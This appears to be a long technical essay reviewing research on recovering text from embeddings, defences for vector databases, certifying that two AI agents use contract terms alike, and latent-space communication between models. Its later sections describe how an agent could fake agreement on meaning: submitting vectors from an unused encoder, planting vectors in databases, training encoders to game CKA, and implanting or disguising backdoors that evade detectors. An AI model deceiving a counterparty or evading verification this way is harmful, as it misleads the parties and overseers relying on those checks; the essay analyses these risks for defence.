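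The first test tried to infer facts about a text. The attacker embeds a list of labels with the known encoder and picks those closest to the translated vector. For 800 tweets with 19 possible topics, the attack succeeded if the closest label was correct. For 8,192 patient records with 2,673 possible disease descriptions, it succeeded if at least one of the ten closest was correct. The table averages the success rates, in percent, over the 14 translation directions between encoders with different base networks and the six between BERT-based encoders. The last column shows the results when the known encoder embeds the original text, which an attacker would not have.

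| Test | Encoders | Untranslated vectors | Translated vectors | Original text embedded by the target encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a tweet | Different base networks | 11 | 30 | 29 |
| Topic of a tweet | Both BERT | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| Disease in a record | Different base networks | 9 | 20 | 89 |
| Disease in a record | Both BERT | 66 | 53 | 98 |

For tweets, translation lost almost none of the information this simple method could use. But the method does poorly even with the original text, and 30% accuracy on 19 topics is not impressive if some topics are much more common than others. Always guessing the most common topic might do about as well.

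The medical results show a real but limited leak. Between unrelated encoders, translation roughly doubled the success rate, from 9% to 20%, while an attacker with the right encoder would have reached 89%. A record can also mention many diseases, which makes it easier for at least one of ten guesses to be right. Between BERT-based encoders, translation lowered the score in all six directions, so the attacker would do better to skip it.

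Jha and colleagues then tried to recover text from 50 emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose internal mail is public. They translated each email's vector and ran ZSInvert on the result. They then showed the original email and the reconstruction to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, and asked it a yes-or-no question: did the reconstruction leak "any information" about the original? For the best pairs of encoders, GPT-4o answered yes for as many as 80% of the emails. The highest figure for tweets was 67%.

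This is a count of partial leaks, and the reconstructed texts are far from the originals. An email to someone named John about trades on a certain date became a text containing "future transactions may await John G". An email about an expense report ready for approval became a garbled line about an upcoming expense statement. The reconstructions reveal a first name and a subject, but not the trades or the amounts.

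The 80% figure also has no baseline, because Jha and colleagues do not report the judge's rate of yes answers when the reconstruction comes from a different email. That rate could be well above zero, since office emails have much in common. The sample is also small, and 40 yes answers out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Finally, the figure comes from the best encoder pairs, which may include BERT-based encoders whose vectors match without translation.

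Vec2vec lets an attacker sort a stolen archive of embeddings by subject and pick out some names and facts, but rarely recover the exact wording. The main obstacle is probably translation error, because the inverter reconstructs text from a vector that lies some distance from the correct one.

### Noise and substitute vectors

That error suggests a defence of deliberately adding a similar error to the stored vectors. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, added random noise to GTR embeddings and attacked them with vec2text. The noise was small, turning a vector by about 15 degrees if they added it separately to each coordinate. They compared the noise with their own defence, in which a language model writes ten short queries that a user might type to find a document, and the database stores the vectors of those "shadow queries" instead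 of the document's own vector.

The table shows their results averaged over ten datasets. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between the recovered text and the document, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stored vectors | Words recovered (ROUGE-1) | Search quality (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Original documents plus noise | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Shadow queries | 0.27 | 0.42 |
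| Shadow queries, attacker knows the defence | 0.34 | 0.42 |

Adding noise to the vectors cut the recovered words by more than half and barely reduced search quality. But vec2text was trained on clean vectors. An attacker who trained it on noisy ones might recover more, so 0.40 is a best case for the defender.

Shadow queries did better still, but they require ten vectors per document, and their low ROUGE-1 score may overstate how well they protect it. Text recovered from their vectors has an average ROUGE-1 of 0.27 with the documents, and the shadow queries themselves score only 0.28. The attacker may well be recovering the queries almost intact, with the score low because a short query repeats few of a document's words. Together, the ten queries for a document contain about 65% of its words. One of the paper's example queries asks whether raising the level of a certain protein shrinks tumours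 in multiple myeloma. A query like that, written for one patient's record, would disclose the diagnosis despite a low ROUGE-1 score.

### Secret rotations

A defence that leaves search unaffected would be more attractive than noise. One proposal is to multiply every vector by a secret number, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can undo this by scaling each vector back to length 1. A secret rotation looks stronger. It changes every coordinate but preserves every cosine similarity, so searches return the same results if the owner also rotates the queries.

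*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested three published schemes of this general kind, which let groups with different permissions share one database. Some of them add noise, distortion or extra coordinates. In two of the schemes each group has its own secret map, and in the third all groups share a rotation and each has its own added coordinate. The schemes worked as access control in these tests. Every query returned at least one document the user was not allowed to see when no scheme was used, and none did when one was.

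These protections did not keep the vectors secret. An attacker with 200 to 400 pairs of original and protected vectors could estimate the map between them by least squares, well enough to reproduce 80% of the top ten search results. The number of pairs needed hardly changed when the encoder's vectors grew from 384 to 1,024 coordinates. Fewer pairs than coordinates can be enough because real embeddings vary mostly along a smaller number of directions. For these encoders, 159 to 291 directions held 90% of the variance. Adding noise limited the accuracy of the reconstruction but did not increase the number of pairs needed.

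The company hosting the database could largely recover the permission groups without any pairs. When Nouyep and colleagues clustered the protected vectors with k-means, the clusters matched the permission groups almost exactly. This happens because an encoder's vectors share a large average component, and rotating each group separately points that component in a different direction for each group.

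Nouyep and colleagues measured reconstruction only with pairs, though they note that unsupervised alignment methods can work without them. The steps of mini-vec2vec suggest that a secret rotation would not hinder it. Suppose the owner has replaced every vector x with Rx, where R is the rotation. R preserves all distances and similarities within the space, and the method uses only these to find its first matches. With the same random choices, it therefore produces the same matches. If W was the map for the original vectors, the new map undoes R and then applies W, so the translation should be as accurate as it was without the rotation.

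This is an inference from how the method works, not the result of an attack on a protected database. If it is right, a secret rotation gives at most the protection of an unknown encoder, and possibly less. An attacker who knows which public encoder the owner used can embed similar texts with it, producing a space that differs from the protected one only by the rotation. The fitted map could then be much more accurate than a map between two different encoders, and an inverter for that encoder could work nearly as well on the mapped vectors as on unprotected ones.

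The attack would still need a sample with a similar mix of subjects and enough vectors (vec2vec failed with 10,000). The access-control test had only 400 documents per group, so giving each small group its own rotation and changing it often might leave too little data for an unpaired attack. That defense would not stop an insider who can collect a few hundred pairs.

### Private queries and encryption

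A search service that runs its own encoder normally sees every query as text. In *Transform Before You Query* (2025), He, Fei and colleagues use translation to prevent this. The user asks the service to embed some harmless texts, embeds the same texts with a small encoder on their own computer, and fits a map between the two spaces from these pairs. The user then embeds each query locally, translates the embedding and sends only the result.

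Vec2text recovered much less from these vectors, with its ROUGE-L score falling from 77 to between 13 and 24 out of 100. With a small neural network as the map, the share of relevant documents fell by at most 7 percentage points among the first 100 results, but by 6 to 16 among the first five. The loss is therefore modest for a system that re-sorts a long list, but considerable for one that shows only the top few results.

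The attack can expose the subject of a private query even when the recovered text has a low ROUGE-L score. One user asked where in the body "fe", the chemical symbol for iron, is best absorbed. The attack returned a muddled passage about iron absorption that shared hardly any of the query's wording.

He and colleagues argue that the service can't find the user's map because it would have to guess among practically unlimited combinations of encoder and map. But unpaired translation estimates a map from data, so the number of possible maps offers little protection once the service has collected many queries from the same user. He and colleagues believe their method would also resist vec2vec to some extent, but they tested it only against vec2text.

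Fully homomorphic encryption avoids the weakness of these defences by letting the service compute similarities without seeing them, but He and colleagues cite a time of nearly two days for one query over 4,096 items, about 42 seconds per item. Encryption that preserves comparisons between distances takes less computation, but it was one of the three schemes that Nouyep and colleagues broke with a few hundred pairs. For most organisations, the practical answer is to restrict access to stored vectors, and limit how long they are kept, as strictly as for the original texts, as Elaasar and Lopes recommend.

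### Proving agreement by sharing vectors

Two parties who want to compare vectors have to share them, so they can't protect the underlying text by restricting access. Suppose two hospitals use separate AI systems to sort messages from patients, and want to know whether both systems apply the label "urgent" to the same kinds of message. Each hospital could send the other the vectors of the messages its system marked as urgent. If the vectors are detailed enough to show which kinds of message count as urgent, a successful translation also shows the other hospital what the patients wrote about.

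Sending only a table of the dot products between messages is no safer than sending the vectors under a secret rotation, because the other hospital can factorise the table to recover the vectors up to an orthogonal map. Sending each message's similarities to agreed anchors is less safe, because the other hospital can embed the anchors and any guessed message with its own encoder and check whether the similarities match.

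The hospitals could instead embed only made-up messages that both can read. No patient's words would leak, but every such message gives the other side a known pair. A basic check of a translation uses 30 or more pairs, and Chen and colleagues needed only 15 to match most of two databases. A more thorough test would therefore make each hospital better able to read the other's patient messages if their vectors ever leaked. Comparing only the two systems' decisions on the made-up messages would avoid this, but the hospitals could then not use the vectors as evidence.

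## Testing whether two AI agents use a term in the same way

The two hospitals can directly test whether their systems use a term in the same way by comparing only the systems' decisions on made-up messages. The same test works for any term in an agreement between agents, such as "delivered" in a shipping contract or "personal data" in a data-sharing one. We assume for now that both agents answer honestly.

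### Certifying a term

Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, turn this idea into a procedure. In their example, a policy agent tells another agent to "flag high-risk cases". If the first means any cause for concern and the second counts only severe cases, the system fails while both agents appear to enforce the same policy. The procedure tests one term at a time:

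1. Both agents receive the same cases, each with a public identifier, and judge whether the term applies. The possible verdicts are assent, dissent and neutral.
2. A public ledger records every verdict, so an outsider can check the result.
3. A program counts the k cases on which both agents gave a definite verdict, and the c contradictions among them, where one agent assented and the other dissented.
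4. The program computes an upper limit u on the true contradiction rate. The term passes if u is no higher than a chosen threshold τ. There is also a coverage requirement: of the cases on which at least one agent gave a definite verdict, both must have done so on a large enough share.

For decisions on which they have to agree, the agents then use only the terms that passed.

The approach draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who in 1960 described a linguist learning an unknown language by noting which situations prompt its speakers to assent to a sentence. Quine recognized that someone who assents whenever a rabbit appears might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and that the pattern of assent can't show which. This hardly matters for a contract, since the parties only need to agree on which cases the term covers.

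The upper limit is the Wilson bound, a standard formula from statistics:

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

Here p = c/k is the observed contradiction rate, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With no contradictions the formula simplifies to z²/(k + z²), so 52 comparisons are enough to certify a term at a threshold of 5%. One contradiction raises the requirement to 87 comparisons, and two raise it to 118.

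Schoenegger and colleagues state that if a term passes, its true contradiction rate is below the threshold with 95% probability. This guarantee is slightly too strong. The Wilson bound is an approximation, and a term with a true contradiction rate of 5% has a 6.9% chance of passing 52 comparisons without a contradiction. More importantly, the bound limits how often a bad term passes, which is different from the share of passing terms that are bad. Suppose two agents test 1,000 terms, of which 100 match perfectly and 900 have a contradiction rate just over the threshold. About 45 of the 900 would pass by chance, so nearly a third of the 145 passing terms would be bad.

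### What the experiments found

The first experiments simulated two agents with six colour terms. The figures are averages, with a threshold of 5%.

| Simulated agents | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Terms certified, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy, plus random noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| One agent differs on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Unrelated random policies | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

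The floor of about 2% in the contradiction rate comes from the noise, which flips 1% of each agent's verdicts. Because the test is cautious, an average of more than two of the six terms failed in the first row, even though the agents had identical policies. A term with a true contradiction rate of 2% would pass a test of 100 comparisons only about 40% of the time. In the last row, where the agents had unrelated policies, 95 of 100 runs correctly certified no terms.

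Meanings can also drift after a term has passed the test, for instance when a company updates one of the models. In a simulation, disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Repeating the test on fresh cases removed the term that had drifted and brought the rate back to about 2%. Schoenegger and colleagues sketch a way to restore such terms, in which the agent with more definite verdicts on record keeps its meaning and the other adopts it. That may be enough for two programs in one company, but two companies with a contract would probably want people to settle the question.

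The only test with language models used two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers trained each copy on 150 content-moderation examples, with different mixes of labels so that the two would diverge. Of six terms, "benign" and "sensitive" passed, and keeping only those two reduced disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%. The evidence is thin because the final check used 50 cases, so two terms gave at most 100 comparisons, and the 2.6% probably reflects one or two contradictions. The terms that failed, and were therefore removed, were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which are most of the words a moderator needs.

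Three features of the procedure weaken what a certificate is worth:

- Only outright contradictions count against a term. The simulations required both agents to give definite verdicts on just 10% of the relevant cases. A term could pass with 52 agreements out of 520 cases, even if one agent had a view on each of the other 468 and the other agent had none.
- The bound covers single terms. If a decision depends on ten terms, each with an independent 5% contradiction rate, the agents would differ on at least one of them in 40% of cases.
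- Agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk", as Schoenegger and colleagues point out. They may also agree on "sensitive" in medicine and differ on it in politics, which the test will miss if it contains no political cases.

### Identical geometry, different boundaries

Comparing embeddings takes far less computation than comparing verdicts. Embedding a vocabulary of 20,000 terms takes 20,000 runs of each agent's encoder, while collecting 300 verdicts per term from both agents takes 12 million queries. Embeddings can also suggest which terms to test against each other when the agents use different words. A courier's agent might record a "closed stop" where a retailer's agent records a "delivered" parcel, and a translation between their embedding spaces could map one term close to the other.

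Translating between two agents' embedding spaces can't show what threshold either agent uses to apply a term. Suppose a courier's agent and a retailer's agent have identical embedding spaces, so they get the same scores when they measure how well the term "delivered" matches a description of what happened to each parcel. If the courier's agent counts a parcel as delivered from a score of 0.5 and the retailer's agent from 0.7, they will disagree about a parcel that scores 0.6.

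| What happened to the parcel | Score | Courier's agent | Retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer signed for it | 0.95 | assent | assent |
| Left in a locker the customer chose | 0.75 | assent | assent |
| Left with a neighbour | 0.62 | assent | dissent |
| Left on the doorstep and stolen | 0.55 | assent | dissent |
| Still in the van | 0.15 | dissent | dissent |

The agents disagree about whether the retailer owes payment for the parcel left with a neighbour, even though CKA between their embedding spaces is 1 and every term translates to itself. They disagree because their thresholds differ, and the thresholds are not part of the embedding space.

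Differences in usage can change a term's vector, but often by too little to detect. Suppose a term's vector is the average of the situations in which an agent applies it, and the agents share 99% of these situations. Even if the remaining 1% point in unrelated directions, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. The text translators built by Jha and colleagues and by Dar produced vectors whose average cosine similarity to the true ones was roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so translation error would hide such a difference. An agent's encoder may also be a separate model that plays no part in its decisions.

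It therefore makes sense to use geometry first to propose pairs of terms, then verdicts to test the pairs that matter. A translated term that lands among unrelated words is a reason to look closer, but even one that lands in the right place still needs testing.

### How many cases to test

If agents disagree on a fraction d of cases, the chance that n random tests all miss the disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ.

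| True rate of disagreement | Missed by 100 tests | Missed by 300 tests | Missed by 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 74% |

If two agents disagree on a fraction d of cases, a tester needs about 3/d random cases to have a 95% chance of catching a disagreement. So 300 tests without a disagreement are good evidence only that the rate is below about 1%. For a courier with a million parcels a year, that still allows up to about 10,000 disagreements.

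Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Two agents may agree that every record containing a name is "personal data" but disagree about records containing only a device identifier. If such records are one in 10,000, even 3,000 random tests will probably include none, though sharing a single batch of them could break the law. A tester who deliberately picks ten of these records will find the disagreement. Even if the agents differ on only half of all such records, the chance of missing it is about 0.1%.

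A tester can deliberately choose past disputes, cases on which one agent was neutral, and clear cases changed one detail at a time until a verdict flips. Deliberate sampling finds only the kinds of case that somebody thought to include, so random cases are also needed. They can expose a common disagreement that nobody expected, and they allow an estimate of the overall rate of disagreement. A deliberately chosen sample would overstate that rate unless the tester weights each kind of case by how often it occurs.

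Repeating a case on which the agents disagree helps to separate noise from a real difference in how they use the term. A random error will usually disappear on the repeat, while a difference in which cases the agents think the term covers will persist. The parties can then write a rule to settle it, such as that a parcel left with a neighbour counts as delivered once the customer confirms it.

### Passing internal states instead of words

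Some researchers want agents to communicate without words, which would leave no terms to test. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Interlat. One language model writes a plan for a task, and a second model receives the first model's hidden states, the vectors that the first model used to choose each word of the plan.

The receiver can't use these vectors without training. Du and colleagues added a small adapter to process them and jointly trained the receiver to solve the task, respond as it would to the written plan, and respond differently to a message from another task. During training they also replaced a random share of each message, starting from its beginning, with ordinary embeddings of the words in the written plan. Without this mixing, success on familiar tasks fell from 70% to 33%, and without the adapter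 it fell to 4%.

The table gives the success rate, in percent, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a receiver of 7 billion parameters.

| Message to the receiver | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for this task | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| The same plan as text | 64.3 | 62.4 |
| Hidden states for another task | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| None | 62.1 | 62.2 |

The gain is smaller against a stronger baseline, a single model trained on complete written plans, which reached 67.1% on familiar tasks and 64.9% on new ones. That model also did slightly better than Interlat on mathematics problems overall. Hidden states also worked as messages between model families. A receiver built on Meta's LLaMA succeeded on about 71% of tasks with messages from a Qwen model, roughly the same as with messages from its own family.

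In the third row of the table, a message from the wrong task was no better than no message, so the receiver evidently used the message's information about the task at hand. However, its training rewarded it for reacting to exactly this swap. The result does not show whether the two models apply any concept to the same cases.

In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pass one language model's key-value cache to another. The cache holds the intermediate results that the model's attention layers keep for every token it has read. An adapter first trains for 30,000 steps to turn the sender's cache for a text into the cache the receiver would have produced for the same text. It then trains for another 2,000 steps on school mathematics and science questions. The first phase uses paired data, and every new pair of models needs its own adapter in each direction. *KV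 Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative, LSC, which aligns every model's cache with one shared space.

The gains were largest when only the sender saw the question. Across six pairings of Qwen3 models, receivers solved 82% to 91% of GSM8K school mathematics problems from the translated cache, compared with 19% to 57% from a text message. This is evidence that the cache conveyed content, because a receiver can't answer a question it has not seen. With a Mistral sender and a Qwen receiver, the cache did better than text on the three benchmarks used in training and worse on the three others. Chen and colleagues measured the method's accuracy and the computation it required, but did not test whether sender and receiver use any term in the same way.

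When the receiver can see the question, higher accuracy is much weaker evidence of communication. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, replaced each message with one that the same sender had produced for a different problem. On one set of mathematics problems, the cache raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points, but 8.3 of those points remained after the swap, so more than half of the gain did not depend on what the message was about.

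In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the receiver a task that required information from the sender. The sender read four invented names, each paired with an invented code word. The receiver saw only a code word and had to choose the matching name, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three published systems. When the researchers put the pairs into the receiver's prompt as text, the receiver scored almost 100% in every case.

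| System | Correct message | Another example's message |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, two copies of one model | 100 | 11 |
| KVComm, sends some layers of the cache between copies of one model | 32 | 23 |
| Cache-to-Cache, trained map between different models | 23 | 23 |

With LatentMAS, accuracy fell below chance when the receiver got the wrong message, because it acted on that message and chose the name that was correct for the other example about 64% of the time. Cache-to-Cache, the only one of the three methods that connected different models in this test, transferred no detectable content. The test may be unfair to Cache-to-Cache, which fuses the caches of two models that have read the same input, according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026). The models in this test had not read the same input.

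On ordinary benchmarks, which the receiver could solve alone, swapping the messages changed LatentMAS's accuracy by less than 2 points. On medical questions, wiping the message lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while swapping it lowered accuracy by only 0.4. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a better benchmark score is not enough to show that one agent's thoughts reached the other.

Their swap could be extended to test whether two agents use a term in the same way. The sender would read a report of a parcel left with a neighbour and pass only its cache to the other agent, and the tester would ask both agents whether the parcel was delivered. Agreement on many such reports would be evidence that the transfer preserved the boundary of what counts as delivered. Without that kind of test, internal states are harder to check than words, because people can't read them. Sending them could also expose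 the text they were computed from, as sharing embeddings can.

### What agent protocols provide

Agents from different companies increasingly connect through published protocols, which specify how they find each other and what form their messages take. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 such protocols and scores each on three layers: delivering messages, structuring them, and making sure both sides understand them in the same way. Most protocols support delivery and structure well. Support for shared meaning is sparse, so developers add it through prompts and custom code.

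The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced to connect models to tools, is typical. It provides a machine-readable description of each tool's inputs, so an agent can send a valid request to a function named "book_flight". But it has no way to check that the agent and the tool use "booking" in the same way, for example whether an unpaid reservation counts.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol goes further by letting an agent ask for clarification. For example, an agent told to book a flight to Springfield can ask whether the sender means the one in Illinois or Massachusetts. This helps when an agent detects the ambiguity, but in the parcel example neither agent has any reason to ask, because each already has a definite meaning for "delivered".

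Agora, a protocol proposed in 2024, has the agents negotiate in ordinary language and record the result in a document that defines the fields, the units and what counts as success. A fingerprint computed from the text identifies the document, so neither side can change it unnoticed. The document could also list borderline cases with the agreed verdict for each. The agents renegotiate if an exchange fails, so if they understood "delivered" differently, they would return to the question only after something had visibly gone wrong.

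Older standards such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, from the 1990s and early 2000s, tried to fix meaning in advance with formal, logically defined vocabularies, which took a lot of work to maintain and were too rigid for open settings. *G²CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) revives part of that idea for language-model agents in industrial maintenance. The agents share one graph of parts, faults and procedures, and they send each other operations on it instead of sentences. A request about bearing B-4521 names that exact node, so another agent can't look up the wrong bearing. In tests on 500 synthetic scenarios and 21 real maintenance cases, the paper reports 73% less text between agents and a 34% improvement in completing tasks over agents that used free text.

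Agents that share a graph don't need to translate between vocabularies, but their owners must be willing to build and maintain it together. A shared graph is also better at establishing which concept a term refers to than which cases the concept covers. For example, two agents can point to the same "bearing failure" node and still disagree about whether a particular vibration alarm should count as one.

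## Whether an agent could fake agreement on meaning

The tests so far rely on both agents answering honestly. In the parcel example, the courier earns more if "delivered" covers parcels left with neighbours, and may prefer that the retailer not learn this before signing the contract. The courier, or its agent, might then try to make the two systems appear to agree.

No published experiment appears to have tested a strategic agent that distorts its embeddings to fake agreement on a term. The evidence comes from related problems, such as the reliability of similarity scores, attacks on vector databases and tampering with encoders.

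### Why matching vectors do not bind an agent

Suppose the courier submits a vector for each term in the contract. The retailer's program might compare these with its own by translating one set into the other, computing CKA, or matching terms by the distances within each set. In each case, the result depends only on the two sets of vectors, not on the courier's later decisions. Two couriers who submit the same vectors get the same score, even if only one of them counts a parcel left with a neighbour as delivered.

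The courier may not need to fake anything, since the agents in the earlier parcel table would pass a geometric test despite their different thresholds. Distorting its vectors would help the courier only if the real ones would fail the test, for example if its "delivered" lay closer to "dispatched" than to "received".

The argument assumes that the agent can choose its vectors independently of its decisions, so a remedy has to remove that freedom or examine the decisions.

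### Vectors from an encoder the agent does not use

The easiest deception requires no training. The courier embeds the list of terms with a public encoder, submits those vectors, and uses a different model to make decisions about parcels. If the retailer uses the same public encoder, the two sets of vectors will match perfectly. The retailer could notice that the courier's vectors come from a public encoder, but that is weak evidence of bad faith because honest companies use public encoders too.

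Vector databases have a similar weakness, since they usually accept a vector without checking that it came from the text stored beside it. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) exploited this by making vectors first and attaching texts to them later. They placed the vectors at the centres of clusters, where almost no real embeddings lie. The squared distance between two random points averages about twice the squared distance from either point to the centre, so in a space with many dimensions a vector at the centre is often closer to a query than any real document. Planted vectors amounting to 1% of the collection reached the top ten results for 46% to 94% of queries, depending on the collection and the encoder.

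The researchers then tried to detect the planted vectors by running trial searches and removing any vector that came up unusually often. The table shows the percentage of top-ten results that were planted vectors.

| Collection | Made from the database's own vectors: before removal | After | Made from public search queries: before removal | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 7.1 | 93.4 | 91.9 |
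| MS MARCO | 54.9 | 1.5 | 39.0 | 17.4 |
| Natural Questions | 52.9 | 1.6 | 81.5 | 68.1 |

The filter used stored documents as its trial searches, so it mostly missed vectors placed where users' questions tend to fall. These attacks hijack searches rather than fake the meaning of a term, but they suggest that checking for statistical oddities catches only the kinds of tampering the tester anticipated.

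Re-embedding all the texts with a new model removed the planted vectors completely, although Li and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive to do often. The retailer could do something similar by running the courier's encoder itself, which would take little compute for a few thousand terms. But the courier would have to hand over the encoder, and the retailer still wouldn't know whether the courier's decisions depend on it.

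### An encoder trained to match

The courier could also retrain the encoder it really uses, so that chosen terms lie where the retailer expects them. The nearest evidence comes from Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They retrained a network that classified 85.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, both to keep its outputs close to the original ones and to produce a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers. They could raise or lower the scores between all layers, and accuracy stayed at about 85.4% either way. They also made the table of scores form pictures, including a Christmas tree and a goblin, without accuracy falling below 85.3%. In another test, they gave wide networks nearly the same score pattern as a narrow one and lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy.

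CKA is easy to manipulate because a few extreme vectors can outweigh all the others. Davari and colleagues worked out what happens if one copies a set of embeddings and moves a group S of the items very far away in the copy. The CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m_S‖² / E‖x‖² · √D

Here ρ is the share of items in S (at most half), m_S is their average vector before the move, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the vectors (after centring), and D is the effective number of dimensions over which the data spread. If S is one ordinary item out of 10,000 and D is 25, the limit is about 0.0001 × 1 × 5 = 0.0005. The score is then as low as if the spaces had almost nothing in common, even though the other 9,999 items haven't moved relative to one another.

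Extreme vectors can also raise the CKA score. When the researchers trained the network to show high CKA between all its layers, without specifying how it should do so, the vectors for part of one image class moved far away from all the others.

A CKA score can also stay high while something important changes, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting minor directions barely changed CKA but considerably reduced what a simple classifier could learn from the vectors. The difference between a parcel handed to a customer and one left next door could be encoded in such a direction.

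Other measures may be harder to fool by accident. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared how well several measures track differences in what networks can do. CKA did poorly on some tests, while the Procrustes distance, the error left after the best rotation, did consistently well. But nobody had trained those networks to deceive the measures, and an agent that knows which measure the other side uses could probably train against it.

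Davari and colleagues controlled every layer they compared in these experiments, whereas the courier has to match the retailer's vectors. To do that, it would need the retailer's vectors for the terms, or a good guess at them. If it has them, it can fit an encoder to them by ordinary training, so this deception seems feasible, though it would take more work than submitting another encoder's output. Davari and colleagues advise caution whenever the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as it usually is with another company's agent.

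### An encoder that is sound except on a few inputs

A backdoor is an implanted rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and leaves its behaviour on other inputs unchanged. The trigger can be a single odd word, but *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes work that uses fragments scattered across a conversation, and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses attacks triggered by any input on a chosen topic. In the parcel example, the courier's encoder might embed every description normally except those that mention one large customer.

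In theory, such a rule can be impossible to find by testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to add one to any model using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester without the key has no practical way to produce an input that activates the rule, however many queries they make. For some learning methods, even full access to the model's weights and training data doesn't reveal it. The paper covers supervised models such as classifiers, but the argument about queries presumably also applies to an encoder.

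Attackers in practice use cruder methods, which leave traces in the embeddings. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied image generators with altered text encoders. In their main example, a trigger word makes the generator produce black-and-white pictures. They measured how far each prompt's embedding had moved from its position in the clean encoder, using one minus the cosine similarity. Prompts that asked for a black-and-white style, without the trigger, had moved 9.4 times as far as neutral prompts. As a result, the altered model sometimes drew a colour picture when asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor that produced blurry pictures and 1.5 for one that produced dogs.

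Their explanation is that training pulls the triggered inputs towards the target and is meant to keep ordinary inputs in place, which warps the space around the target. A general benchmark misses this because few of its prompts lie in that region. If 20 of 10,000 test items move by 0.5 and the rest stay put, the average movement is only 0.001. Testing many items close to the disputed term would make the change far easier to see. However, Chen and Zhu measured the change by comparing the altered encoder with the clean one. The retailer wouldn't have the clean one, so it would have to compare the courier's encoder with its own, and two encoders can differ even when neither has been altered.

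An attacker can also reduce the traces. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) reports that an attack designed to evade its detector succeeded in evading it, but the attack then worked only about 70% of the time instead of nearly always. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) describes research on backdoors in embedding models as still at an early stage, so both the attacks and the detectors may change.

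### Fixing the encoder in advance

One reply to the main argument is to make the agent commit to its encoder before the test. A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Publishing it doesn't reveal the file, but any later change to the file gives a different fingerprint. If the agent publishes a fingerprint of its encoder before receiving the test items, it can't retrain the encoder to suit them undetected.

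In *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a search service commits to its stored vectors by publishing a fingerprint of them. If a customer challenges a result, the service must prove that the published search procedure returns exactly that result on that version of the collection. The proof reveals nothing else about the collection, and the customer can check it in milliseconds. This would expose a service that skipped steps or answered from an old version. Two agents could likewise commit to their tables of term vectors. If one of them made decisions by searching its table, a proof could show that it had used the table it committed to.

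Qiu and colleagues note that their system doesn't prove which encoder produced the vectors and can't force a service to supply a proof. A contract can treat a refusal as a failed test. The larger problem is that a commitment fixes an encoder but doesn't guarantee its quality. If the courier had distorted the encoder or planted a backdoor beforehand, it would be committed to that altered version.

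### Proving which model ran

The next step is to prove that a particular answer came from the committed model. Full cryptographic proofs can do this, but one existing system takes about 15 minutes per answer for language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduced the time needed to produce a proof to milliseconds by checking only a small sample of the computation:

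1. The company running the model commits to every activation it computed for the query.
2. The client picks a random output neuron and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it, using the agreed model's weights.
3. The client picks one of those neurons at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input.

The client follows a whole path because a false answer usually leaves inconsistencies only in the late layers. If only the last two of 20 equally large layers were inconsistent, a check on one random neuron would fall in those layers 10% of the time, while a whole path passes through both.

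The approach builds on Klabunde and colleagues' point that models with different outputs must usually have different activations somewhere. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion parameters, the check always caught a substituted model that behaved very differently. It also withstood several attempts to forge the activations, but the researchers don't claim it would withstand all of them. It suits settings with many queries, since even a check that catches cheating only 10% of the time has a 99.5% chance of catching it at least once in 50 independent queries.

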